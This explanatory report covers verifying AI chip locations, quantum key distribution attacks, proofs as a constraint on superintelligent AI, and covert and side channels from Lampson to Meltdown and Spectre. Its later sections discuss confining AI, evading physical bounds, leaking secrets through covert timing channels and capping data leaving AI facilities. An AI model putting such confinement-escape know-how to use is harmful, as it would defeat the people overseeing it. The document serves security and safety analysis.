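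Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so assuming that the signal travels only through fibre lowers the distance limit for a 10-millisecond reply from 1,500 to 1,000 kilometres. Nearly all long-distance traffic uses fibre, but radio signals through air travel at almost full speed, so the lower figure holds only if the responder has no radio link. It therefore depends on an assumption about equipment and is no longer a hard physical limit. Subtracting the signing time also requires an assumption. If the server assumes that signing takes 4 milliseconds, the limit falls from 1,500 to 900 kilometres, but a responder that signs faster could be farther away.

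Whether this matters depends on the distance between where a chip is supposed to be and where it might be diverted. Avellar and Grunewald name Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia as places with a high risk of diversion. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and the Chinese province of Yunnan begins about 800 kilometres from Bangkok.

| Reply time | Hard limit | Limit at fibre speed | Does it rule out Hainan, for a server in Singapore? | Does it rule out Yunnan, for a server in Bangkok? |
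|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | 500 km | Yes | Yes |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | Yes | No |
| 15 milliseconds | 2,250 km | 1,500 km | Only if the signal used fibre | No |

Using more servers narrows down the location, because the responder must lie inside every server's circle, but the method is still much less precise than GPS. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. To prove that the responder is within 20 miles, a server would have to receive the signed reply within about a fifth of a millisecond of sending its request. However, AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre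 and that attackers can fake them.

### What a quick reply proves, and what a slow one doesn't

A quick reply proves that whoever holds the key is near the server, provided that the server's clock and position are right and that nobody can forge the signature, which is a hardness assumption. It does not prove that the key is still inside the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access might extract the key, and then the chip and the key could be in different countries. A smuggler would have a reason to help separate them. Brands and Chaum's protocol had a related weakness, because it could not stop a keyholder who willingly helped an accomplice near the verifier. Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by small peculiarities of its hardware, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale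 tests.

A slow reply doesn't show that a chip is far away, because the network may be busy or the owner may have added a delay. A reply that took a fifth of a second could have come from anywhere on Earth. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is near Singapore, but not that it is in China. When a reply is too slow to clear the chip, somebody has to find out why.

Some proposed systems also estimate a chip's position from typical network delays. These estimates can be more precise, but an owner can distort them. Avellar and Grunewald list three weaknesses: the owner could slow replies down, speed them up with unusually fast connections, or take control of a landmark server. Only control of a landmark server can defeat the hard limit set by the speed of light, provided the key is still in the chip. Added delay only enlarges the circle, and no connection is faster than light. Regulators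 who want to rely on the hard limit have to accept the larger circle and put servers close enough to make it useful.

The check also works only on a chip that is installed, switched on and connected. It can't detect a diversion during shipping or warehousing, as Avellar and Grunewald note. This gap is serious because investigators have found that smuggling typically happens in transit, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A diverted chip would later fail to reply from its approved site, but a missing reply is informative only if somebody keeps a register of where each chip should be and expects regular replies. Avellar and Grunewald recommend such a register.

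A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it or what it is computing. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia without moving any chips. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department announced a rule on such remote access on 16 November 2026. The department argued that renting could otherwise bypass the restrictions on hardware. A safety case could use a timed reply to support the claim that a particular chip has not left the region. It would need much more evidence to support the claim that a rival state cannot train a dangerous model, including evidence about rented chips, domestic chips and chips that never reply.

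### Two assessments from September 2026

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed the method for AI chips in 2024. Its report *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald's September 2026 paper, which also began as an IAPS report, gives a higher estimate: under $1 million for the firmware (the low-level software built into the chip) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the server network. The server cost range matches an earlier IAPS estimate, cited by Transformer, of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each.

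These sums are small for the industry. Transformer also cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. A year of the most expensive server network would cost about 1% of that. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as "high", the same as for on-site inspections, and consider it less invasive. They would use it as a continuous first check, with video or physical inspections when something looks wrong.

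CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), also published in September, is more reserved. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and predicts that the checks would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evasion. But it also says the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost would deter.

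CSET found timed replies better than the alternatives. It required any method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only timed replies and physical inspections passed. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. This is strong evidence of the method's relative value, but it doesn't show how many chips the method would catch, and it could still miss most of the smuggling.

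The two assessments disagree less than their ratings suggest. Both recommend combining timed replies with inspections, and both accept that determined smugglers could evade the checks. Avellar and Grunewald consider a mechanism valuable if it makes evasion more expensive, and CSET supports location checks for a similar reason. CSET's wording is safer to use in a safety case, because readers could easily mistake "high" effectiveness at enforcement for a high chance of knowing where every chip is.

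The value of a lead also depends on the agency that follows it up. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls within the Commerce Department, has a small budget and outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not be enough.

They differ more clearly on who should run the servers. Avellar and Grunewald would have chip manufacturers run them, while CSET wants a third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET has the better argument, because the limit holds only if the operator is honest about the server's clock and position, and a manufacturer that reports diverted chips may lose customers.

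Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than impossible. This suits a system that produces leads to investigate, but it would not be enough for an argument that relied on every chip being where its key appears to be.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether they have been diverted. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, with a matching bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version unanimously in March 2026. The original bill set the deadline for this requirement at 180 days after enactment, and the committee's version allows a year.

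Under the committee's text, the Act would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms. The department could require periodic on-site audits instead of a timed reply, and those audits would not use the speed of light. Rehman (2026), who is not a lawyer, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, so an owner could prepare for them.

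Industry groups opposed the bill from the start. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and others called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a review of technical feasibility first. In March 2026 the association, which counts Nvidia among its members, described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster says Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine. Researchers have already demonstrated a rudimentary version of the tracking on Nvidia's H100 chip, which is better evidence than a private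 remark.

Security and trust are harder objections to answer. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that a tracking system would add a network path to the part of the chip that protects confidential data, and that the landmark servers would become targets. Avellar and Grunewald propose a limited interface between the tracking function and the rest of the chip. That should reduce the risk, though any new firmware can contain flaws. Nvidia has publicly raised the concern that foreign customers will suspect hidden controls. After Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips in 2025, it said that they contained no "kill switches" or backdoors. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause stating that the Act does not require a kill switch. The clause addresses what the law would require, but customers may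 still prefer chips that aren't tracked.

Nvidia has since moved some way towards tracking. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. On 30 November 2026 it said that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States will have to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 chips, but it has given no start date for the requirement. Voltgrid News reports that the signed self-reports behind the tool work only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. A signed location report is only as reliable as the system that produced it. The speed of light limits how far away a chip can be only if a server that the auditor trusts times the chip's reply.

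Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Senators from both parties questioned him about smuggling at a hearing on export controls on 3 December 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

In early December 2026 the Act could still be added to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had just backed a set of chip measures for that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Foster plans a stricter bill in the new year that would require an advanced chip to have a verified licence before it could connect. This licence would be an engineered cap on the chip's use, and could stop a smuggled chip from working even if nobody knew where it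 was.

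## Quantum key distribution: a proof from physics and the devices that did not match it

Quantum key distribution (QKD) lets two people agree on a secret encryption key by exchanging faint pulses of light. The usual ways of agreeing on a key over a public line depend on the assumption that some computational problem is hard to solve. QKD instead depends on physics, because an eavesdropper who measures the light disturbs it in a way the users can detect. Some vendors have therefore said that the laws of physics guarantee its security. In 2010, researchers were able to defeat two commercial systems because the detectors did not behave as the security proofs assumed. A much more ambitious plan, to control a superintelligent AI with mathematical proofs, faces the same problem, since the actual machine may not behave as the proofs assume.

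### Agreeing on a key with single photons

Charles Bennett, who showed that computers do not have to erase information, published the first QKD protocol with Gilles Brassard in 1984. Most systems in use today follow it, according to Technopolis' *Quantum key distribution research report* (2026), which the British government commissioned.

The sender, Alice, transmits single photons (particles of light) and encodes one bit in the polarisation of each. For each photon she chooses at random between an upright pair of directions, where 0° means 0 and 90° means 1, and a diagonal pair, where 45° means 0 and 135° means 1. The receiver, Bob, also chooses a pair at random and measures the photon with it. If he chose the same pair as Alice, he gets her bit. Otherwise his result is random. Afterwards they announce which pair they used for each photon, but not the bits, and keep only the bits for which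 their choices matched.

An eavesdropper, Eve, doesn't know which pair to use. She can't copy the photon and wait for the announcement, because quantum mechanics has no operation that copies an unknown state. If she measures a 45° photon with the upright pair, she gets 0° or 90° at random, and the photon she sends on has no trace of the original 45°. She picks the wrong pair half the time, and Bob then gets the wrong bit half the time, so a quarter of the bits that he and Alice keep will disagree. Alice and Bob detect this by comparing a sample of those bits. The chance that Eve causes no errors in n compared bits is (3/4)<sup>n</sup>, which for 100 bits is about three in ten trillion.

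Subtler attacks cause fewer errors, and imperfect equipment causes some without any attack. Alice and Bob therefore blame every error on Eve. As ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper* (2020) explains, they calculate the most she could have learned and shorten the key accordingly. (ANSSI is France's cybersecurity agency.) Shortening works because someone who knows only one of two random bits knows nothing about whether the two are equal. For a long exchange under the 1984 protocol, the standard proof guarantees a secret fraction of

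r = 1 − 2h(Q)

where Q is the error rate and h(Q) = −Q log<sub>2</sub> Q − (1 − Q) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − Q). One h(Q) covers the information that Alice and Bob reveal while correcting errors, and the other covers what Eve may have learned from the photons. An error rate of 2% leaves 72% of the bits, 5% leaves 43%, and about 11% leaves none.

### What the proof assumes

This mathematical bound holds even if Eve has unlimited computing power. But it applies to a model in which the source emits the right states, the detectors respond as ideal detectors would under quantum mechanics, the random choices are unpredictable, and nothing else leaves the two laboratories.

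Alice and Bob must also know that they are talking to each other. Otherwise Eve could run the protocol separately with each of them. The US National Security Agency's *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources* points out that QKD cannot provide this assurance, so users need either a key they already share or public-key cryptography. Public-key cryptography brings back a hardness assumption, but one that only has to hold during the exchange. If Eve recorded everything and broke the signatures ten years later, she would still not learn the key. This is QKD's best advantage over methods that depend on hard problems throughout.

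Theorists noticed early that real lasers sometimes emit two photons at once, so Eve could keep one while the other reached Bob undisturbed. Because they knew about this mismatch, they could include it in the model. Later protocols estimate how often it happens, and later proofs allow for it.

### The detectors that failed in 2010

*Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination* (2010) reported that Eve could learn the whole key from two commercial systems, ID Quantique's Clavis2 and MagiQ Technologies' QPN 5505, without causing the errors that Alice and Bob look for. The security proofs did not cover this attack because they assumed that Bob's detectors respond to single photons and that an outsider cannot choose their results. Under bright light, the detectors stopped registering single photons and behaved like ordinary light meters, which an outsider could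 control completely. The researchers expected most systems with the same kind of detector to have this flaw.

In safety-case terms, this was an undercutting defeater. Alice and Bob could measure their error rate correctly, but a low rate no longer implied that nobody was listening. More measurements would not have helped, because an attacked system and a safe one gave the same reading.

The researchers reported their findings to both makers before publishing. ID Quantique introduced countermeasures, and MagiQ replied that it had discontinued the model. In 2016 Anqi Huang and colleagues, some of them from ID Quantique, tested a later countermeasure and found that it too depended on an unrealistic assumption about the detectors. The NSA cites published attacks going back to 2001, so the 2010 result was not an isolated oversight.

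### Testing the devices without trusting them

One response is to use protocols that don't require users to trust the detectors. In protocols proposed in 2012, Alice and Bob both send photons to a station between them, and the key stays secret even if Eve runs the station. Alice and Bob still have to trust their light sources.

Device-independent protocols go further and test the equipment's behaviour directly. Alice's and Bob's devices play a game without communicating. In each round, each device receives a random question, 0 or 1, and answers 0 or 1. They win if their answers match, unless both questions are 1, in which case they win if their answers differ. Devices that fix their answers in advance can win at most 75% of rounds. To win whenever the answers should match, both would have to give the same answer whatever the question, and they would then lose when both questions are 1. Devices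 that share entangled particles can win up to about 85%, because their results are more strongly correlated than any fixed answers could be.

A score reliably above 75% shows that the answers did not all exist beforehand, so Eve cannot have held a complete list. The higher the score, the less she can know. Detectors under her control, like those of 2010, would fail the test. But every round has to count, because otherwise a rigged device could report a lost photon whenever its answer would lose the round. Ordinary optical equipment loses most photons over long distances, which makes the test very hard to pass.

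Researchers first achieved device-independent quantum key distribution in 2022. An experiment with trapped ions in Oxford produced 95,628 secret bits in about eight hours, over 3.5 metres of fibre. Two other experiments that year, one with single atoms and one with entangled photons, showed that the method could work over several hundred metres, but they did not run long enough to produce a secure key.

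In *Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached 11 kilometres. A round begins only after a detector midway between two distant atoms signals that they have become entangled, so photons lost on the way do not lower the score. In 624 hours the team collected 1.2 million entangled pairs. The devices won the equivalent of about 83% of rounds, enough for an estimated 135,300 secret bits, which is 0.06 bits per second or one 256-bit key every 71 minutes. At 100 kilometres the atoms were still entangled well enough to produce a key, but only in the limit of a very long run. The fibre was on spools, and all the equipment was in one laboratory. In *Long-distance device-independent quantum key distribution with standard optics tools*, Ishihara, Brendan and colleagues (2025) calculated that simpler equipment could also cover long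 distances, but they did not build it.

| Assumption | Ordinary QKD | Device-independent QKD |
|---|---|---|
| The light source emits the states in the proof | Needed | Not needed |
| The detectors respond as the proof describes | Needed | Not needed, but they must be good enough to pass the test |
| The random choices are unpredictable and independent of the devices | Needed | Needed |
| No secret settings or results leak out | Needed | Needed |
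| Alice and Bob can authenticate their messages | Needed | Needed |
| The ordinary computers that process the key are trustworthy | Needed | Needed |
| Quantum mechanics is correct | Needed | Needed |

The assumption about leaks is hard to meet, since even ordinary processors leak secrets through the time and power they use. In the 11-kilometre experiment, stray light from the atoms could have revealed the results. Lu and colleagues blocked it by switching off a laser between attempts and adding filters that let through less than one part in ten million. The device-independent proof therefore still relied on the filters working, though a filter is much easier to test than a single-photon detector.

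The speed of light could support part of this assumption. If the devices are far enough apart, neither can receive the other's input before it has to produce its own output. Reading an atom took 5 milliseconds in the main experiment, during which light travels 1,500 kilometres, so the devices were not far enough apart. The team has also shown a readout that takes 35 microseconds, which would require a separation of a little over 10 kilometres. Distance would stop the devices from coordinating their outputs, but not from sending results to Eve later.

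The chance of failure that the proof itself allows is easier to reduce. Lu and colleagues first accepted a one in 100,000 chance that the key was not secure. They lost only a third of the key when they made this limit ten billion times stricter. But the stricter limit gives no extra protection against a leak nobody has noticed.

### Why security agencies prefer other methods

The NSA does not recommend QKD for American national security systems. It describes QKD's security as "highly implementation-dependent rather than assured by laws of physics". It also objects that QKD needs special hardware, which is harder to upgrade than software, and that anybody who disturbs the line can stop the users from getting a key. *NSA Still Says No to QKD, With a New Certification Case* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the NSA kept this position in an October 2026 statement and added that the security of a certified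 system can erode in use. If so, equipment in use may no longer match its laboratory certificate.

Distance also limits quantum key distribution, because standard fibre delivers about 1% of photons over 100 kilometres and only one in ten billion over 500. An ordinary amplifier can't make up for this loss, because it would disturb the photons just as an eavesdropper does. Long connections therefore often pass through relay stations that hold the key, and the users have to trust the people who run them.

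European agencies take similar positions. Technopolis notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre does not support QKD for government or military use. In their joint *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution*, the French, German, Dutch and Swedish agencies (ANSSI, BSI, NLNCSA and the Swedish National Communications Security Authority) say that QKD is currently practical only for niche uses. All these agencies prefer post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers are believed unable to solve. ANSSI adds in *Should Quantum Key Distribution be Used for Secure Communications?* that the overwhelming majority of current attacks do not exploit cryptographic weaknesses, so money spent on QKD could leave more common dangers unaddressed.

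The agencies have thus chosen an unproved assumption over a proof from physics. This is reasonable, because what matters is the chance that the whole system fails, and software is easier to inspect and repair. Most of the 38 specialists that Technopolis interviewed expected people to use QKD as an extra layer alongside post-quantum cryptography. They attributed its problems to immature technology rather than fundamental flaws, though a quarter of them worked for QKD suppliers. An extra layer is valuable if users combine the two keys so that Eve has to defeat both methods, because a mathematical breakthrough and a faulty detector are largely independent failures. Every use of QKD that Technopolis found was still research, a testbed or a pilot.

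### Proofs as a limit on superintelligence

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using proof and physical law to constrain AI of any intelligence. They argue that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what is provably impossible". AI could write powerful software, but each program would need a proof that it meets a specification approved by people. Special hardware would check the proof and refuse to run any program without a valid one. A DNA synthesis machine would likewise refuse an order that lacked a proof of safety.

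The plan assumes that nobody can fake a proof, which holds if the checking program is correct. Tegmark and Omohundro add that checking a proof takes little computation even when finding it is very hard. One checker that can handle all of standard mathematics is only about 300 lines long, so people could trust a proof without understanding it. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would soon be able to find the proofs, and AI systems have since become very good at writing machine-checked ones.

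A more doubtful premise is that people can write the specification and model everything it mentions. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials. But a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so the system could satisfy this specification and still let the thief in.

Critics say that modelling the harms people fear most is far beyond present science. Proving a DNA sequence harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a person has about 36 trillion cells that are more complicated. The model would also need data on the body's current state. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes. A speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published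 by the research organisation FAR.AI, compared the request for such a proof to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Proponents answer that the physics of everyday matter is known and that engineers have reliable models of the materials they use. They add that people can design new systems to be easy to verify, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary ones. That is a good answer for a lock or a processor, but it does not help with the human body, which was not designed for verification and whose behaviour nobody can calculate from the basic laws. A conservative rule, such as making only sequences on an approved list, would avoid the need to predict much of the biology, but it would also block useful research, and its safety would depend on the quality of the list.

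The next premise is that the hardware matches its model, and this premise failed for QKD. Critics use the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified the design of its landing navigation, which ruled out certain design errors for every permitted input. The verification did not prove that the rover would land safely, or even that no transistor would fail. Anyone given a proof about a machine must also inspect the actual machine to find out whether it matches the one in the proof.

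Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge much of this. Their list of unsolved problems includes a theory of provably compliant hardware, trustworthy sensors and proofs that a device will detect every physically possible attack. They mention a demonstration in which a hidden component slowly stored charge until it opened a backdoor in a chip. QKD was an easier case because it had a short protocol, well-understood physics and a precise definition of secrecy, yet the device still differed from the model. The game with entangled particles certifies QKD's secrecy from the devices' outputs alone, but nobody has found a comparable test that certifies that an AI is harmless.

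Some proponents say they aim to secure the software, chips and networks that an AI might attack, not to prove that the AI itself behaves well. This less ambitious plan is much more plausible, and safety cases could use it for specific claims, such as that a program never reads outside its own memory. Critics reply that a flawless program can still do harm elsewhere, for instance by sending an ordinary-looking request that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's server. To rule that out, the proof would have to model every server the program might reach.

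Finally, the plan needs everyone with powerful hardware to adopt it. Tegmark and Omohundro propose global standards, and expect verified programs to mostly replace neural networks in use, because the networks are too messy to verify. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified tools but argues that giving up general-purpose AI for them would be uncompetitive. A developer who ignored the standards could have a more capable system.

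Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that no other approach can guarantee safety. They reason that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some way of violating it must exist, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. Such a violation must exist if the model is fully specified, but an AI will not always be able to find it. For example, nobody can prove that a guess will never open a lock with a 256-bit key, because some string of bits does open it, but finding that string by guessing is infeasible. A proof about the model also does not exclude violations that exist only in the device, such as those found in Clavis2.

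*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that a safety proof could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This is possible, but the attacks on QKD required no new physics.

### Bounds that do not depend on software

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of an ambiguous idea such as "harm" is necessarily incomplete. He also reports a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. He therefore proposes physically enforced safety bounds that hold whatever state the software is in.

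The claim about specifications is more damaging to Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme than the claim about NP-completeness. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, which people can design systems to avoid. It also fits the scheme quite well, because a correct solution to an NP-complete problem is always quick to check once found.

Protections that don't depend on software can prevent harm when the software fails. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients. Its maker had used software for protections that earlier models had built into hardware. One earlier model, the Therac-20, had a similar software error, but its hardware interlocks prevented overdoses.

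An interlock of this kind is an engineered cap, specified as a number rather than a definition of harm, so technicians can test it without understanding the software. It works when a measurable quantity such as dose, force or temperature causes the damage. An AI that does harm by sending messages needs very little of any of these, so a physical bound on it would have to restrict its communication.

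## Computer isolation, covert channels and side channels

Computer scientists have been trying since at least 1973 to restrict what a program can communicate. They have closed many of the paths by which information leaks out of an isolated program. They can also measure how much information some of the other paths leak, but it is much harder to know that they have found every path.

### Lampson's confinement problem

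In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it would not pass the data to the program's owner. A tax calculator, for example, has to read a person's income. If it calculates badly, the customer has the wrong results as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

One way to isolate a program is to list what it may read and write and forbid everything else. Lampson described several leaks that such a list might miss. The program could encode data in the bill it sends for its services, which its owner is entitled to see. It could also alternate between heavy and light use of the computer, while a second program on the same machine detected the changes in its own speed. Lampson called this second kind of path, which nobody designed for communication, a covert channel. Programs that share a machine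 affect each other in many ways, and a list of permissions covers only the ones its designers had in mind.

Other programs also affect the workload, so this channel is noisy. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code gets the message through as long as the effect is not zero. If noise flips each signal with probability Q, the channel can carry 1 − h(Q) bits per signal, where h is the binary entropy function, also used to calculate key length in quantum key distribution. If 45% of signals are flipped, each signal carries only 0.007 bits, but a thousand signals a second would carry 7 bits a second, enough to send a 256-bit key in about 35 seconds.

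Forbidding a program from calling any other program would confine it, but Lampson considered this impractical because even routine requests to the operating system count as calls. The operating system therefore has to be trustworthy and block every channel. Lampson thought the number of channels was finite, but doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify them all in even a moderately complex system.

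Once a channel is known, the operating system can make the program's use of the shared resource follow a pattern the customer chose beforehand, for instance by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. Lecture slides from Portland State University (2007) quote Lipner as saying in a 1975 paper that closing the covert channel seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". For customers who could accept some leakage, Lampson had already suggested limiting its rate as a less demanding alternative.

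### The Defense Department's acceptable leak

The US Defense Department set numerical thresholds for covert channels in its criteria for secure computers. The National Computer Security Center first published the criteria in 1983, and the department adopted them in December 1985. One section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, classes a channel as "high" if it carries more than 100 bits per second, and as acceptable in most settings if it carries less than 1 bit per second. The guideline also recommends that systems be able to audit, wherever possible, the use of any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds.

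The upper figure was roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. It seemed wrong to call a system secure if secrets could leave it as fast as an ordinary device displayed text. The lower figure was a concession to cost, because slow channels were deeply embedded in the design of most systems and removing them would have slowed down legitimate users. Both reasons concern computers, and neither concerns the harm that a leak could do. The time a leak takes depends on the size of the secret:

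| Secret | One bit in ten seconds | 1 bit per second | 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit encryption key | 43 minutes | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Page of text (3,000 characters) | 2.8 days | 6 hours 40 minutes | 4 minutes |
| One-megabyte photograph | 2.5 years | 3 months | 22 hours |
| One-terabyte file | 2.5 million years | 250,000 years | 2,500 years |

The acceptable rate protects a large archive well but gives almost no protection to a key, and a thief who already has an encrypted copy of the archive needs only the key to read it. The rate should therefore be judged against the shortest piece of information that would let the attacker do the harm. Proposals to cap the data leaving AI facilities depend on the model weights being as large as the file in the last row, and on there being no short secret that could substitute for them.

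A limit on the rate of a leak also has to come with a limit on its duration. At 1 bit per second, a program could leak about 4 megabytes in a year. If the users replaced their 256-bit key every minute, the program could leak only 60 bits before the next key arrived, leaving 196 bits, far too many to guess. But a program that remembered old keys could send the remaining bits later, and anyone who had recorded the messages could then decrypt them. Lampson therefore required a confined program to keep nothing from one use to the next.

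### Timing analysis in the 1990s

The program in Lampson's problem leaks information on purpose, whereas a side channel leaks it unintentionally through the ordinary physical effects of computing. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (Randal, 2023) traces the idea to 1956, when MI5 bugged a telephone beside a cipher machine in the Egyptian embassy in London. The clicks as a clerk set the machine each morning revealed enough about its settings for British codebreakers to read the messages.

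In 1996, cryptographers still judged a cipher mainly by what an attacker could work out from its messages. Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that year that an attacker who also knew how long each calculation took could find the whole secret key. People already knew that timing could leak something, but they intuitively expected it to be very little, such as how many of the key's bits were ones.

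The secret-key calculation that Kocher timed on a 120-megahertz Pentium took about 0.42 seconds and typically varied by less than 0.06%. Part of this variation depended on the key. With 250 timings, a statistical test could distinguish a right guess about a small piece of the key from a wrong one 88% of the time.

The two main systems affected, Diffie–Hellman and RSA, dated from 1976 and 1978. Kocher's first public warning, a mailing-list post called *Announce*, came in December 1995, so the flaw had lasted 17 to 19 years. By then quite a few existing products were potentially at risk.

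The most obvious remedy Kocher considered for timing attacks is to make every calculation take the same time. This is slow, because every calculation has to last as long as the slowest, and difficult, because the processor and the compiler (the software that translates a program into machine instructions) can introduce timing variations the programmer did not intend. Adding random delays only makes the attacker collect more timings. The number needed grows with the square of the noise, so a hundredfold increase in noise raises it from 1,000 to 10 million, which Kocher did not consider an adequate margin.

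The third remedy, blinding, is much cheaper. RSA's secret operation raises a message y to a secret power x, and a matching public power e undoes it. Before the operation, the computer picks a random number v and multiplies the message by v<sup>e</sup>. In RSA's arithmetic,

(y · v<sup>e</sup>)<sup>x</sup> = y<sup>x</sup> · v

so dividing by v afterwards gives the right answer. The attacker no longer knows which number the computer worked on and can't predict how long it should take. Blinding adds about four multiplications to a calculation that needed around 352 in Kocher's test, a cost of about 1%. Kocher expected it to hide the key in practice, but warned that it does not provably prevent timing attacks, since somebody could in theory sabotage the calculation so that its timings still gave away the key.

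### Meltdown and Spectre

To save time when the next step depends on a value that has not yet arrived from memory, a processor continues on a predicted path and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. This work also brings data into the cache, a small, fast memory, and the data stay there after the results are discarded. Another program can then detect what the cache holds from how quickly the computer responds. Designers had assumed that wrong predictions did not affect security, because the program never receives the discarded results.

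Two papers in January 2018 showed how much this could reveal. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) reported that an ordinary program could read the operating system's protected memory, and sometimes the data of other customers on the same cloud machine. The program could read up to 503 kilobytes per second, about 40,000 times the rate that the Defense Department called high. The attack didn't require a software bug. It also didn't contradict the processor's official description, which left out how the cache responds to discarded work. As with the light detectors in quantum key distribution, the device didn't match the model of it.

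Spectre affected a wider range of processors, including those of Intel, AMD and ARM. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) traced the failure to an assumption behind all software isolation, that the processor faithfully carries out a program, including its safety checks. A processor can instead predict the result of a check and run the instructions that follow before the actual result is available. Spectre also weakened an earlier defence, cryptographic code written so that its use of the cache revealed nothing about the key. Programmers had considered only the instructions that the program officially executes.

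Meltdown affected Intel designs from at least 2010, about seven years before researchers found the flaw in 2017. The underlying techniques date back to the 1960s. According to Randal, a 2005 paper by Percival identified the essential ingredients more than a decade before anyone showed how serious they were. Randal attributes the delay to a culture in which designers measured speed and paid little attention to security.

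Meltdown could be fixed with fairly little effort and loss of performance. Researchers had already developed a suitable change to operating systems, called KAISER, as a defence against a different attack. Brendan Gregg, an engineer at Netflix, wrote on his blog (2018) that the slowdowns from the Meltdown patches were the largest of their kind he had ever seen. Even so, he expected Netflix to lose only between 0.1% and 6% of its performance, according to The Register's *Meltdown's Linux patches alone add big load to CPUs* (2018). Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, found that hardware fixes in newer processors had cut the slowdown tenfold for work that relies heavily on the operating system.

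Spectre still has no complete fix. Behrens found that the JavaScript slowdown from software protections had stayed roughly constant, because even the latest processors still needed them. Stopping the processor from guessing at any branch made one JavaScript engine 2.8 times slower on a standard test, so its developers chose narrower protections. A colleague then accidentally removed some of these while trying to speed up the engine. In 2023 Randal judged that the usual combination of fixes covered only a small subset of the known variants.

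### Physical attacks on trusted enclaves

A trusted enclave is a protected area whose data the processor keeps encrypted in memory, so that even the company running the server should not be able to read it. The processor can also attest to a remote user that the enclave is genuine. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*, quoting Ars Technica, lists AI, finance and defence contracting among the fields that rely on enclaves from Intel, AMD and Nvidia.

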